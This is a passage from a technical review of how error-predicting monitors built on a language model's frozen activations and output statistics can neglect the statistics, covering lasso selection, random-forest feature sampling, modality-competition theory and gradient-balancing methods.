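With 500 examples, a statistic with an AUROC of 0.55 would usually enter the model after at least one useless neuron, and a strong penalty would exclude it. A statistic with an AUROC of 0.70 has a correlation of 0.35, far above chance. More data helps faster here than in ridge regression, because chance correlations shrink with the square root of the number of examples.

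A good statistic can enter a linear probe late if it overlaps with an informative neuron. Suppose the neuron has a correlation of 0.40 with the label, the statistic has 0.35, and the two have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The neuron enters first. As its weight grows, it explains most of what the statistic would have explained, and the statistic enters only when its correlation with the unexplained part has fallen to 0.15. With 500 examples, a neuron that has a correlation of 0.17 with the label by chance would enter before the statistic. This hardly matters on the training task, since adding the statistic to the first neuron raises the explained share of the variance only from 16.0% to 16.2%. It could matter on a new task where that neuron no longer predicts the label.

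If the neuron is an exact copy of the statistic, the lasso penalty is the same however the weight is divided between them, so the penalty doesn't favor keeping the statistic over the neuron.

Chance correlations also affect designs that select neurons before training another classifier. With 500 examples and 4,096 irrelevant neurons, the 300 most correlated neurons would each have a correlation of at least 0.08. Ha and Vo selected 300 neurons by correlation. Liu and colleagues selected 100 by correlation, 100 by lasso weight and 100 by mutual information, a measure of dependence that also captures curved relationships. Both designs applied the selection only to neurons, so no neuron could displace the output statistics at that stage.

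### How often a forest can use the statistics

A decision tree sorts examples through a series of yes-or-no questions, called splits, such as whether the entropy is above 0.8. For each split, a random forest usually draws a random sample of the features and tries thresholds on those alone. It keeps the split that best separates the labels, then repeats the process on each of the two resulting groups. A feature left out of the sample for a split can't be chosen there, however useful it is.

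Liu and colleagues' forest had 150 trees, each at most eight splits deep, and sampled 45 features at every split. For multiple-choice questions it received 300 selected neurons and five output statistics. The chance that the sample contains at least one statistic is

1 − (260/305)(259/304)(258/303)(257/302)(256/301) = 0.55.

How far this chance falls as the activations multiply depends on how the number of sampled features grows with the number of inputs.

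| Features sampled at each split | 305 inputs | 4,101 inputs | 20,485 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 55% | 5% | 1% |
| Square root of the number of inputs | 25% | 8% | 3% |
| One third of the inputs | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| All inputs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first split in each tree matters most because every example passes through it. With 45 features sampled at each split, about 83 of the 150 trees could use a statistic for their first split when the monitor reads 300 neurons. That falls to 8 trees with 4,096 activations and one or two with 20,480. If an answer passes through eight splits in a tree, the chance that a statistic was available for at least one of them is 99.8% with 300 neurons, 36% with 4,096 activations and 8% with 20,480.

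These percentages would roughly predict the fall in the statistics' SHAP values for Mistral on MMLU, to 29% and then 6% of their value in Ha and Vo's smallest forest. But Ha and Vo's sampling setting is unknown. They used a random forest regressor, which in the common Python library scikit-learn considers every feature at every split by default, according to the library's *sklearn.ensemble.RandomForestRegressor* page. The classifier's default is to consider a random sample of features at each split, equal in size to the square root of their total number, as a table at R-bloggers (2021) shows. If Ha and Vo kept the regressor's default, sampling explains none of the fall.

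A forest can still work well when few of its trees use a statistic. The forest's score is an average over the trees, and the trees that use the statistic all move the score in the right direction, while chance effects in the other trees partly cancel. But sampling limits how large the statistic's share of that average can become.

Liu and colleagues' results show no sign of severe neglect of the output statistics. For free-text answers, they used 20 statistics alongside the 300 neurons, so at least one statistic was available at about 96% of splits. The forest with activations had a higher AUROC than the forest with output statistics alone in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Its AUROC was also higher in 11 of 12 further tests on new subjects or datasets, and tied in the other. The paper also gives input sizes of 4,101 and more, presumably before selection.

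More training data doesn't change the chance of drawing an output statistic at a given split, because that chance depends only on the number of features and how many are sampled. More data can help indirectly if the trees have no depth limit, since larger datasets produce deeper trees with more splits at which a statistic could be drawn.

### Competition from chance splits

A decision forest that tests every feature at each split always has the output statistics available. If one of them equals the target, every tree splits on it first and the forest predicts perfectly, even with 4,096 irrelevant activations. If each split instead tested a random sample of 45 features, that statistic would be available at only 1% of splits.

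Considering every variable causes problems further down the tree, where each split has fewer examples to go on. *Block Forests* (Hornung and Wright, 2019) describes a case with 50 informative variables and 10,000 uninformative ones. A standard forest may split on the uninformative variables more often simply because there are more of them. If it keeps searching among them, it will eventually find one that divides the training examples well by chance, and that split is useless on new data.

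The size of the effect depends on how many examples reach the split. The table compares the strongest chance correlation among 45 irrelevant neurons with the strongest among 4,096. It is a rough guide, since a tree splits on the best threshold rather than the highest correlation.

| Examples at the split | Best of 45 neurons | Best of 4,096 neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
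| 100 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

A statistic with an AUROC of 0.70 and a correlation of 0.35 ranks below the best of 4,096 neurons once fewer than about 110 examples remain. With only 45 neurons, this happens below about 50 examples. Sampling features therefore makes the statistic available less often, but compares it with fewer neurons when it is available. In practice, the statistic falls behind before these thresholds are reached, because each split on it uses up part of its signal.

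By default, scikit-learn's random forest regressor also keeps splitting until the examples in each final group share the same label or can't be divided further. Most splits in such a tree involve few examples, so a feature can easily look useful by chance, and that feature is more likely to be an activation because there are far more of them. This could reduce the share of splits that use the output statistics as the number of activations grows, even in a forest that considers every feature at each split. Chance has much less effect on the early splits, which affect every prediction.

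With more training data, the statistic beats irrelevant neurons at deeper levels of the tree. If each split divides the examples evenly, the statistic beats the best of 4,096 irrelevant neurons at the first three levels with 500 training examples, at the first six with 5,000, and at all eight levels of a tree like Liu and colleagues' with 50,000.

Hornung and Wright ran experiments that help to separate availability from competition. They predicted the survival of cancer patients in 20 datasets that had about 4.5 clinical variables on average. In one set of tests, they combined these with the 2,500 most predictive measurements of gene activity, which made the imbalance similar to the one in Ha and Vo's monitors. With five clinical variables, sampling the square root of the number of inputs at each split would make at least one clinical variable available at about 10% of splits. They tuned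 the number of inputs that the standard forest sampled, but even the largest number they tried would have raised that share only to about 18%.

One study compared a standard decision forest with several versions that treat the two groups of variables differently. One version could favour splits on clinical variables when it compared candidates, but it still drew the candidates from all the variables together. It performed almost the same as the standard forest (p = 0.238 after correcting for multiple tests). A second version used the same kind of weighting but drew candidates from each group separately, so clinical variables were always available. It performed significantly better than the standard forest (p = 0.026 after the same correction). Changing how candidates were compared made little difference as long as clinical variables were rarely among them.

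The best version, which also left out whole groups at random, beat the standard forest in 17 of the 20 datasets. In five of them, the gain was more than 0.05 on the C index, the chance of ranking two patients' survival times in the right order. The gains tended to be larger where the clinical variables were more predictive. *Large-scale benchmark study of survival prediction methods using multi-omics data* (2020) likewise found that a boosted regression favouring the clinical variables was very competitive, but warned that favouring them could hurt performance where they contain less information.

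These results show that a standard forest can underuse a few good features among thousands. Applying them to monitors is an extrapolation, because output statistics are more likely than clinical variables to be redundant. A fair test on a monitor would train Ha and Vo's 4,101-input forest twice, once with 45 sampled features at each split and once with 45 sampled activations plus all five statistics. If the second forest had a higher AUROC on held-out answers from the training task, the first had underused the statistics because they were too rarely available at its splits.

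## Modality competition in jointly trained networks

Gradient descent trains a monitor by repeatedly adjusting its weights in small steps to reduce the training loss. Some signals take far fewer steps to learn than others, so a monitor whose training stops early may neglect the slower ones. In a more lasting problem, known as modality competition, a neural network trained on two kinds of input (or modalities), such as images and sound, may learn one and never properly learn the other.

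### Large signals come first

Take a linear monitor that starts with all its weights at zero and minimises half the mean squared error. Along a direction where the inputs have variance v and don't correlate with the other directions, the weight after t steps of size η is

w(t) = w_final × [1 − (1 − ηv)^t].

Directions with more variance therefore reach their final weight sooner. Suppose each of 4,096 activations has a variance of 1, and a common signal accounts for 10% of each one's variance. The signal adds up across the activations, so the variance along its direction is about 410, while an output statistic on the same scale has a variance of 1. The table uses a step size of 0.001 and assumes that the common signal alone has an AUROC of 0.80 and the statistic alone 0.70, that their scores are independent given the label, and that the other activation directions add no noise.

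| Steps | Common signal, share of final weight | Statistic, share of final weight | AUROC of the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 0.81 |
| 300 | 100% | 26% | 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 100% | 99% | 0.84 |

A larger step size can't remove the delay, because any step above 2/410 would make the fit to the activations diverge.

Stopping training early has nearly the same effect as a ridge penalty. After 100 steps, the statistic has 10% of its final weight. A ridge penalty of 1/(ηt), which is 10 in these units, would leave it with 9%.

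Designers often stop training when the validation loss begins to rise, and noise in the activations can make it rise sooner. With 500 training examples, the 90% of activation variance outside the common signal spreads over at most 500 directions, each with a variance of about 7. The monitor can memorise training labels along those directions several times faster than it learns to use the statistic. The validation loss may therefore rise while the statistic still has little weight, and stopping then would leave that weight small.

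### Huang and colleagues' theorem

With more training steps, a linear monitor would eventually learn to use the statistic. In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved that a simple non-linear network can fail to learn from one of its inputs, however long it trains within the theorem's limits. Their network uses a separate encoder to turn each raw input into features, then adds the encoders' outputs. Both encoders train on one loss. Much of this literature, including this paper, calls the design "late fusion", but late fusion as defined earlier trains each scorer separately, whereas these encoders learn together and can compete.

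The theorem concerns data with a large number of classes, K. Each input contains noise and one feature per class, where a feature is a direction in that input's space. In most examples, the feature of the correct class is the strongest. In a small fraction μ_r of examples, input r is "insufficient": features of other classes obscure the correct one, so input r alone is not enough to classify the example reliably.

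The network's score for class j is

f_j = Σ_l [σ(w_{j,l,1} · x₁) + σ(w_{j,l,2} · x₂)],

where x₁ and x₂ are the two inputs and l counts the neurons that each encoder has for that class. The function σ is zero for negative values, grows like x^q for small positive values, with q at least 3, and becomes linear for large ones. All the weights w start at small random values.

Training then goes through two phases. In the first, what matters is Γ, the best alignment between any of an encoder's neurons and the feature it needs to learn. Each step raises Γ by roughly

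η · A · Γ^(q−1),

where A depends on the strength of the signal. With q = 3, doubling the alignment makes it grow four times as fast, so a small head start turns into a large one. Suppose that one input starts with an alignment of 0.011 and the other with 0.010, and both have the same A. When the first reaches 1, the second is at only about 0.1. With q = 4 it would be at 0.024. In a linear model, by contrast, the speed of learning doesn't depend on the starting weight, so a head start of 0.001 would stay a head start of 0.001 or shrink.

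In the second phase, the leading encoder's neurons have reached the linear part of σ and the loss falls quickly. The other encoder stays near its random starting point until the loss has almost converged. The inputs compete separately for each class, so one input can win for some classes and lose for others. A stronger signal improves an input's chances, but an input with a much weaker signal sometimes wins because its random initial weights were closer to the right feature.

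The theorem compares this network with one trained on a single input. Both reach zero training error. The network trained on input r alone has a test error of about μ_r, so it fails only where its input is insufficient. The joint network's test error is about

p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂,

where p_r is the chance that input r wins and p₁ + p₂ is close to 1. If μ₁ is 1%, μ₂ is 5% and the first input wins 80% of the time, the joint network's error is 1.8%, compared with 1% for the first input alone. A network that had learned both inputs could do much better than either, because they would rarely be insufficient for the same example if the failures were independent.

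Huang and colleagues give a formal lower bound of 1/K on a losing encoder's error, where K is the number of classes. Failing on a single class is enough to produce that error, so the bound is much weaker than their description of the encoder as almost guessing at random. In their experiment on classifying items from images and text, the jointly trained image encoder had zero accuracy on some classes that an image-only network could partly recognise. The better single-input network also beat the joint one overall.

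The number of dimensions in each input doesn't affect which input wins, so the theorem can't explain why size would make a group of five features lose to a group of 4,096.

### Why the leading input slows the other

Competition can arise without the special function σ, because both encoders learn from the same error. In *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024) wrote out the updates for a network that concatenates the outputs φ₁ and φ₂ of two encoders and applies a linear layer, giving the score W₁φ₁ + W₂φ₂ + b. For a monitor with two classes, the update to every weight in either encoder contains the factor p − y, the difference between the predicted probability and the label. The two encoders' updates are connected only through this factor.

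At the start of training, p and the size of the factor are both about 0.5. If the first encoder learns to give a bad answer a score of 4, p rises to 0.982 and the factor shrinks to 0.018. The second encoder then learns from that example about 28 times more slowly, even if it contributes nothing to the correct prediction.

Extra layers make the delay longer. In a linear network where each input passes through two layers of its own, an input's effective weight is a product of two small numbers, and at first it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to the input's correlation with the label. If both effective weights start at 0.0001 and one input's correlation is half the other's, the weaker input's weight has reached only 0.01 by the time the stronger input's weight reaches 1. The later the layer at which the inputs join, the longer the network uses only one of them. When the network has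 more weights than it needs to fit the training data, the bias can become permanent, because the network may remove all the training error using the stronger input before it learns the weaker one.

*Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) proposes a related explanation, the greedy-learner hypothesis. It holds that a network relies on whichever input it learns fastest and doesn't go on to learn the others. The researchers tested networks with two branches that exchange information at several layers. One task was to identify hand gestures from colour video and depth measurements. The colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy when the researchers blocked the information coming from depth, while the depth branch lost only 1% when they blocked the information coming from colour.

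When both branches received identical copies of the same input, many of the trained networks still relied heavily on one branch, but the preferred branch varied from run to run and the imbalance averaged out to zero. When the inputs were different, the networks tended to prefer the same one each time. Random starting weights and different training settings can therefore determine which branch a network prefers when the inputs are equal, while a difference in learning speed produces a consistent preference.

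An imbalance of this kind shows that a network relies more on one input than the other, but it doesn't show that the network underuses the other. If the two inputs are identical, for example, the network can ignore one without losing information. Even with different inputs, the joint networks did slightly better than the best single-input network on two of the three datasets, by 0.8 percentage points on 3D object recognition and 2.2 on gesture recognition.

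The third dataset shows when greedy learning reduces accuracy. It pairs a coloured image of a handwritten digit with a grey one. Colour matches the digit closely in the training data but only weakly in the evaluation data. A network given only the grey images was 99% accurate, while the joint network was 45% accurate because it had relied on colour, which was easy to learn but became a poor predictor when the data changed. A monitor could lose accuracy in the same way by relying on activations, if they predict errors well on the training task but poorly elsewhere.

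Wu and colleagues also found that stronger L1 regularisation, the penalty used in the lasso, made the networks rely more heavily on one input.

### What happens to the encoders

A joint network can perform well even when its encoders are worse than they would be if trained alone. Wei and colleagues found this on VGGSound, a set of videos labelled by the sounds in them. The joint network beat both single-input networks, but its encoders, especially the visual one, were less accurate than encoders trained separately.

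*On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (Du, Teng and colleagues, 2023) measured the loss by freezing each encoder after joint training and fitting a new linear classifier on its features.

| Dataset and input | Encoder from joint training | Encoder trained alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGGSound, video frames | 15.6% | 23.2% |
| VGGSound, audio | 43.4% | 45.2% |
| UCF101, video frames | 75.7% | 77.1% |
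| UCF101, optical flow | 48.1% | 75.0% |

UCF101 contains videos of human actions, and optical flow records how each part of the picture moves. Du and colleagues tried six optimisers on VGGSound, and the encoders remained undertrained with each.

Du and colleagues explain the loss with a simplified model in which a network learns its most predictive features first and stops once the training error is zero. Networks trained separately on each input must each learn enough features to classify the data alone, whereas a joint network can stop after learning a mixture of easy features from both inputs. They prove that, in this model, the joint network learns no more features in total than whichever separate network learns fewer.

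Joint training also lets a network learn how its two inputs relate to each other, which separate networks can't do. Du and colleagues created a dataset in which the label depended only on this relationship. Networks given one input were about 51% accurate, close to guessing, while a joint network was 92% accurate.

In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, Burenko and Vetrov (2026) measured a much more severe failure in a network with three inputs. They divided the photographs in ImageNet's 1,000 classes into three separate sets. Each training example combined three different photographs of the same class, one from each set. An input with a larger set was stronger because a network could learn from more varied photographs. The joint network had one encoder per input and a linear layer that read their concatenated features. After training, they scored each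 encoder using only its part of that layer. They also trained a separate network on each input.

| Approximate share of photographs | Accuracy of the three encoders in the joint network | Joint network | Strongest input alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1%, 1%, 99% | 6.7%, 6.4%, 2.6% | 14.3% | 74.4% |
| 1%, 3%, 96% | 6.1%, 8.7%, 5.2% | 12.4% | 74.3% |
| 1%, 10%, 89% | 6.8%, 7.8%, 7.4% | 13.5% | 73.8% |
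| 1%, 30%, 69% | 6.7%, 6.0%, 6.1% | 10.7% | 71.9% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 41.9%, 42.3%, 42.4% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| 33%, 33%, 34% | 52.9%, 52.9%, 52.5% | 87.1% | 65.4% |

In the first four rows, no encoder in the joint network reached 9% accuracy, although the strongest input alone gave 72% to 74%. In the first row, the encoder with nearly all the photographs did worst. These scores probably understate the encoders' quality, because each encoder was scored with only part of a shared layer, and training had fitted the three parts to work together. But the complete joint networks were only 11% to 14% accurate, so joint training did fail.

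The likely cause is memorisation. One percent of ImageNet is about 13 photographs per class, and in the first row the network trained on each of them about 99 times for every pass through the largest set. Burenko and Vetrov infer that the training loss reached zero before any encoder had learned features that work on new photographs. The network learned fastest from the weakest input, which stopped it from learning from the strongest one.

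The opposite arrangement did much less damage. In a similar experiment with two equally strong inputs, the researchers added heavy noise to one, which made it weaker and slower to learn. Accuracy from that input alone fell from 69% to 7%, but the joint network was still 70% accurate, about as good as the clean input alone. The imbalance in strength therefore matters less than whether the network can memorise the weaker input quickly.

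A monitor can memorise training examples more easily from the activations than from the output statistics, because thousands of activation values can identify an individual example, which five statistics usually can't. Burenko and Vetrov's result suggests that a monitor could rely on the activations and neglect the output statistics even on tasks where the statistics predict better.

### Early damage can last

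*Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (Long, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks recover from early training on blurred images. The networks use a colour image and a depth image to find defects in manufactured objects. After the blurred phase, training continued with the original images. The table gives the AUROC for telling defective objects from sound ones.

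| Training | CFM network | EasyNet network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No blurring | 0.954 | 0.926 |
| Both inputs blurred at the start | 0.784 | 0.748 |
| The same, with 200 extra passes through the original data | 0.793 | 0.750 |
| Both inputs blurred later in training | 0.941 | 0.918 |

In this experiment, extra training repaired almost none of the early damage. This shows that a network's early training can have effects that many more passes through the same data don't undo, and permanent modality competition requires such lasting effects. However, the experiment disrupted both inputs, so it doesn't show that one suppressed the other.

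### Which parts apply to monitors

Most of these networks learned their encoders from scratch. A monitor usually reads activations from a language model that has finished training, and the output statistics it reads come from fixed formulas. How much of the theory applies to a monitor depends on which of its parts are trained.

| Part of the theory | Linear probe on frozen activations | Small neural network on frozen activations | Monitor fine-tuned with its language model |
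| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large signals come first | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A confident group slows the other | Yes, but usually only for a time | Yes | Yes |
| Random starting weights affect the winner | No, with ordinary training | Possible | Possible |
| Joint training leaves encoders undertrained | No | Only if each group has its own layers | Possible for the language model |

A linear probe's loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and with a ridge penalty exactly one set of weights minimises the loss. Training to convergence therefore produces the same probe from every starting point, and random initialisation doesn't determine which group of features dominates.

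The result is almost as firm without a penalty. When a probe has more activations than training examples, it can usually separate the classes perfectly, and the logistic loss then has no minimum because larger weights always reduce it further. But *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that the direction of the weights still converges to the one that leaves the widest margin between the classes. Squared loss is an exception when the starting weights are random, because any part of those weights that the training data doesn't constrain stays in the probe. Starting from zero avoids this.

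The probe also has no encoders to undertrain, so Huang and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem's data don't resemble a monitor's either, because the theorem assumes many classes and a separate direction for each class in both inputs, while a monitor has two classes and perhaps five output statistics. For a linear probe, the remaining explanations for neglect are the order of learning, which matters if training stops early, and the shrinkage of small groups in fully trained probes described in the previous section.

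One of Du and colleagues' results seems to contradict this. They trained the encoders separately, froze them, and fitted a single linear layer on both sets of features, which is close to the design of a joint linear probe. This layer was 84.4% accurate on UCF101, while averaging the two separate networks' predictions gave 86.8%. The layer could have come close to that average by copying the separate networks' output layers, so its training missed a better solution. When they split the layer in two, its video half was 68% accurate and its optical-flow half 53%, compared with 77% and 75% for the separate networks.

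The lower accuracy of the whole layer is better evidence than the poor scores of its two halves, which aren't strong evidence by themselves because training fitted each half to complement the other. Accuracy was likely lower because the encoders had already trained on the same videos. Their features would then separate the training examples unusually well, so the linear layer could reach a low loss without learning how best to combine the features for new videos. A language model's activations don't have this problem, because the model never trained on the monitor's labels. The frozen linear layer also did better than averaging on two other datasets, by 4.9 points on VGGSound and 1.6 on Kinetics-400, another set of action videos.

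A small neural network that reads all 4,101 features is more prone than a linear probe to neglecting the output statistics. Its loss isn't convex, so two training runs can produce different monitors. The output statistics also start at a disadvantage because standard methods draw every starting weight from the same distribution. If the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the five statistics supply only 5/4,101, or about 0.1%, of the variance in each hidden neuron's input. In Huang and colleagues' networks, by contrast, each type of input had its own neurons.

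*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) traces neglected inputs partly to individual neurons that carry features from more than one input in the layers that combine the inputs.

This could happen in a monitor without separate encoders, since every hidden neuron reads both groups of features. A designer can look for this competition by retraining the network from several random starts. If its reliance on the output statistics varies widely between runs and its AUROC on held-out answers varies too, the worse runs are underusing information that the better runs use.

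A monitor fine-tuned end to end most resembles the networks in this literature, because training changes the language model as well as the classifier. The model's earlier training should limit the damage to its activations. When Du and colleagues fine-tuned separately pretrained encoders together, the accuracy of the VGGSound video encoder fell only from 23.2% to 21.9% at the highest learning rate they tried. After joint training from scratch, its accuracy was 15.6%.

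The classifier could still give the output statistics too little weight, even though they have no encoder to damage. If training also updates the language model, its activations may come to predict the training labels almost perfectly, which would shrink p − y and therefore the gradient for the weights on the statistics. This is an extrapolation, since Ha and Vo, Li and colleagues, and Srey and colleagues all kept the language model fixed. Fine-tuning would also change the statistics if they were computed from the model being trained, so a designer who wants entropy to keep its original meaning would need to compute it from a frozen copy.

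## Methods that balance training between inputs

Researchers have proposed many ways to adjust joint training so that a network learns from all its inputs. *BalanceBenchmark* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 of them. Some change the loss that training minimises, and others change only the size of the training steps. The difference matters for a monitor because changing the loss can change which weights are best, while changing the step sizes usually affects only how fast training reaches them.

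### Gradient-Blending

Wang, Tran and Feiszli found in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* (2019) that a network given both video and sound can be less accurate than one given only video. On Kinetics-400, the joint network scored 71.7% and the video network 72.6%. The sound branch overfitted most, learning patterns in the training clips that didn't hold for new ones.

Their remedy, Gradient-Blending, gives each input its own classifier, keeps a joint classifier as well, and minimises a weighted sum of their losses. To set the weights, the designer trains each classifier for a few passes through the data and takes two measurements. G is how far the classifier's loss on held-out examples fell, and O is how much the gap between its held-out loss and its training loss grew. Each loss gets a weight proportional to

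G / O².

If two classifiers have the same G but one has twice the O, it gets a quarter of the other's weight. The formula assumes that the classifiers overfit in unrelated ways.

On Kinetics-400, the weights were 0.63 for video, 0.36 for the joint classifier and 0.01 for sound, and accuracy rose to 74.7%. Recomputing the weights during training raised it to 75.8%. Weighting all three losses equally produced only 70.8%, so the weighting that worked here was very unequal.

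### Slowing or dropping the leading input

*Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (2022) introduced a method that slows whichever input is ahead, and Wei and colleagues later extended it. At each step, the method takes each input's own part of the final layer and computes the average probability that this part gives to the correct class. The leading input's average divided by the other's is ρ. The method multiplies the gradient for the leading input's encoder by

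k = 1 − α tanh(ρ − 1),

where α sets the strength, and leaves the other encoder's gradient unchanged. If the two averages are 0.9 and 0.6, ρ is 1.5, and with α = 0.5 the leading encoder takes steps 77% of their normal size. The full version also adds random noise to the gradients, because shrinking them removes some of the randomness that helps networks generalise.

The usual test is CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 short clips in which actors speak with one of six emotions. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with sound and video as inputs, gradient modulation raised accuracy on CREMA-D from 66.9% to 74.6%. On VGGSound, it raised accuracy only from 52.7% to 53.6%.

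A designer can also remove an input from some training steps, so that the network has to predict from what is left. Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015), in *ModDrop*, dropped inputs at random to make a gesture recogniser robust to missing signals, and their system placed first of 17 teams in a 2014 competition. Wei and colleagues drop only the leading input, with probability

q = q_base × [1 + λ tanh(ρ − 1)],

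where q_base and λ are settings, so a larger lead means more frequent dropping. This reached 75.1% on CREMA-D.

### Separate losses and conflicting gradients

A simpler approach adds a separate loss for each input to the joint loss, with equal weights. Each encoder then has to support a prediction by itself, even when the joint prediction is already good. Wei and Hu (2024) found in *MMPareto* that this raised accuracy on CREMA-D from 66.1% to 71.1%, while gradient modulation reached 69.2%. The video encoder's accuracy by itself rose from 36.6% to 51.3%, close to the 56.1% of a network trained only on video.

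Giving each input a separate loss with equal weight doesn't always help. This lowered accuracy on UCF101 from 82.3% to 81.3% in Du and colleagues' experiments, and had earlier lowered accuracy on Kinetics-400 in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Still, *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization* (2026) found that gradient balancing didn't consistently beat methods with separate losses. Gradient balancing improved results for the weaker input but slightly worsened them for the stronger one.

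Adding losses can also create conflicts, since a step that improves one loss may worsen another. Multi-objective optimisation looks for a step that improves both. Suppose an encoder's gradient is (1, 0) for the joint loss and (−1, 2) for its separate loss. Their sum is (0, 2), which is at right angles to the first gradient, so a small step along it wouldn't improve the joint loss. The shortest weighted average of the two is (0.5, 0.5), and a small step along that improves both. MMPareto uses the plain sum when the gradients don't conflict. When they do, it uses the direction of the shortest average but lengthens the step to match the sum, because shorter steps led to worse generalisation. MMPareto reached 75.1% on CREMA-D.

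Fernando, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization*, give priority to whichever input is furthest from its own best result. Their method, MIMO, minimises

L_joint + λ max_k (L_k − L_k*),

where L_k is the loss of input k's own classifier and L_k* is the lowest loss that input could reach. If one input is 0.05 above its best and the other 0.30, nearly all the extra gradient goes to the second. MIMO doesn't require the inputs to become equally accurate, because a weak input that has reached its own best needs no more help. On CREMA-D it raised accuracy from 60.3% to 76.0%.

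### Whether the gains are real

In *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026) tested four balancing methods and two variants on CMU-MOSEI and CMU-MOSI, a smaller dataset of the same kind. They trained small networks on fixed features of text, sound and video, tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

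| Inputs and dataset | Plain joint training | Gradient modulation | Range across balancing methods | Encoders trained alone, then jointly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound and video, MOSI | 54.9 | 53.3 | 47.3–53.7 | 51.5 |
| Text and video, MOSI | 74.4 | 75.0 | 73.5–75.5 | 75.7 |
| Sound and video, MOSEI | 32.6 | 32.7 | 32.4–33.1 | 32.6 |
| Text and video, MOSEI | 44.0 | 44.2 | 43.6–44.8 | 45.2 |

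No balancing method gained more than 1.2 points, and all of them did worse than plain joint training on MOSI's sound and video. Kaffeza and colleagues argue that training loss is the wrong measure for these methods to use, because a low loss may mean either that an input is informative or only that the network has memorised it. Measuring the inputs on a separate development set made the estimates more stable but didn't produce consistent gains. They didn't test Gradient-Blending, which already uses held-out loss.

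They also built artificial datasets to show the problem. In one, a fast-learning input predicted the label in both training and test data, and slowing its learning lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 97.4%. In another, the fast input predicted the label only in the training data. Slowing its learning was the right response, but accuracy stayed at 10.1%. This is discouraging for monitors that face distribution shift.

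In a third dataset, only one input carried the label, and the network had to combine both inputs to tell which one. Gradient modulation lowered accuracy on this dataset from 88% to 76%. Kaffeza and colleagues attribute the drop to the method slowing learning from both inputs when neither led. But under the rule above, k stays close to 1 when ρ is close to 1, so the size of the drop needs another explanation.

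Other papers report large gains from balancing. *AIM* (2025) reports that every balancing method it tested beat joint training on every dataset, and that its own method gained 13.9 points on CREMA-D and 7.4 on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of 31 kinds of action. *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition* (2025) also reports that all the methods it compared improved on joint training. Fernando and colleagues provide the best evidence for balancing because they show what changed inside the network. MIMO raised the video branch's accuracy on CREMA-D from 22.7% to 59.8%, close to the 61.0% of a video-only network. Joint accuracy rose by 15.7 points and varied by less than a point between runs, so chance can't explain the gain. MIMO also gained 9.8 points on Kinetics-Sounds and 8.3 on VGGSound.

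A weak baseline may account for part of such gains. When Wei and colleagues reduced the batch size from 128 to 32, plain joint training on CREMA-D improved from 61.9% to 66.9%. The original gradient-modulation paper had reported 61.9% for its full method, so the better-tuned baseline beat it without any balancing. Against this baseline, MIMO's gain would be about 9 points instead of 16. Studies can also disagree on whether a method helps. A variant called adaptive gradient modulation scored 4 points above joint training on CREMA-D in Wei and Hu's tests and 14 points below it in Fernando and colleagues'.

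The two sides mostly studied different situations. Balancing helps most when joint training has left a useful encoder badly undertrained, as with the video branch on CREMA-D. On UR-Funny, which asks whether a speaker is being humorous, MIMO gained only 1.4 points, and Fernando and colleagues suggest that the dataset has no severe imbalance to correct. A monitor that reads frozen activations is more like the networks in the sentiment experiments, which also read fixed features and gained little from balancing.

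### Why equal reliance is the wrong target

Gradient modulation and similar methods push the inputs towards equal influence. *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning* (Wei, Luo and Luo, 2025) did the opposite on CREMA-D. It multiplied the gradient for sound, the stronger input, by five, and accuracy rose. Part of the improvement may come from a better learning rate for that branch, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the stronger input was learning too fast.

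They argue that each input's weight should be inversely proportional to the variance of its predictions. If one input's predictions have a variance of 1 and the other's 4, the weights should be 0.8 and 0.2. Their derivation leaves out the covariance C between the two. Including it, the first input's best weight is

(V₂ − C) / (V₁ + V₂ − 2C),

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances. With C = 1, a correlation of only 0.5, the first input should get all the weight and the second none.

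The same reasoning applies to a monitor. In the invented cases below, the activations alone give an AUROC of 0.80, and "equal influence" means both groups' scores have the same spread.

| Output statistics | AUROC alone | Best share of influence | Best AUROC | AUROC with equal influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent of the activations' score | 0.70 | 38% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Independent but weak | 0.55 | 13% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
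| Redundant | 0.70 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Uninformative | 0.50 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Equal influence does little harm when the statistics are good and independent. In the other three cases, the monitor does worse than it would with the activations alone. *Beyond Forced Modality Balance* (2026) describes a related problem during training, in which a low-information input forced to contribute equally starts fitting the errors the better input leaves, including noise. Xu and colleagues measured balance by the difference between the inputs' Shapley contributions and found that greater balance doesn't guarantee better performance.

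Giving both inputs equal influence can still help by accident under distribution shift. In the earlier example where only the activations get worse on a new task, a monitor with equal influence scores 0.68 on the new task, compared with 0.65 for the monitor that is ideal for the training task. The best monitor for the new task would give the output statistics about 80% of the influence.

### What carries over to a monitor

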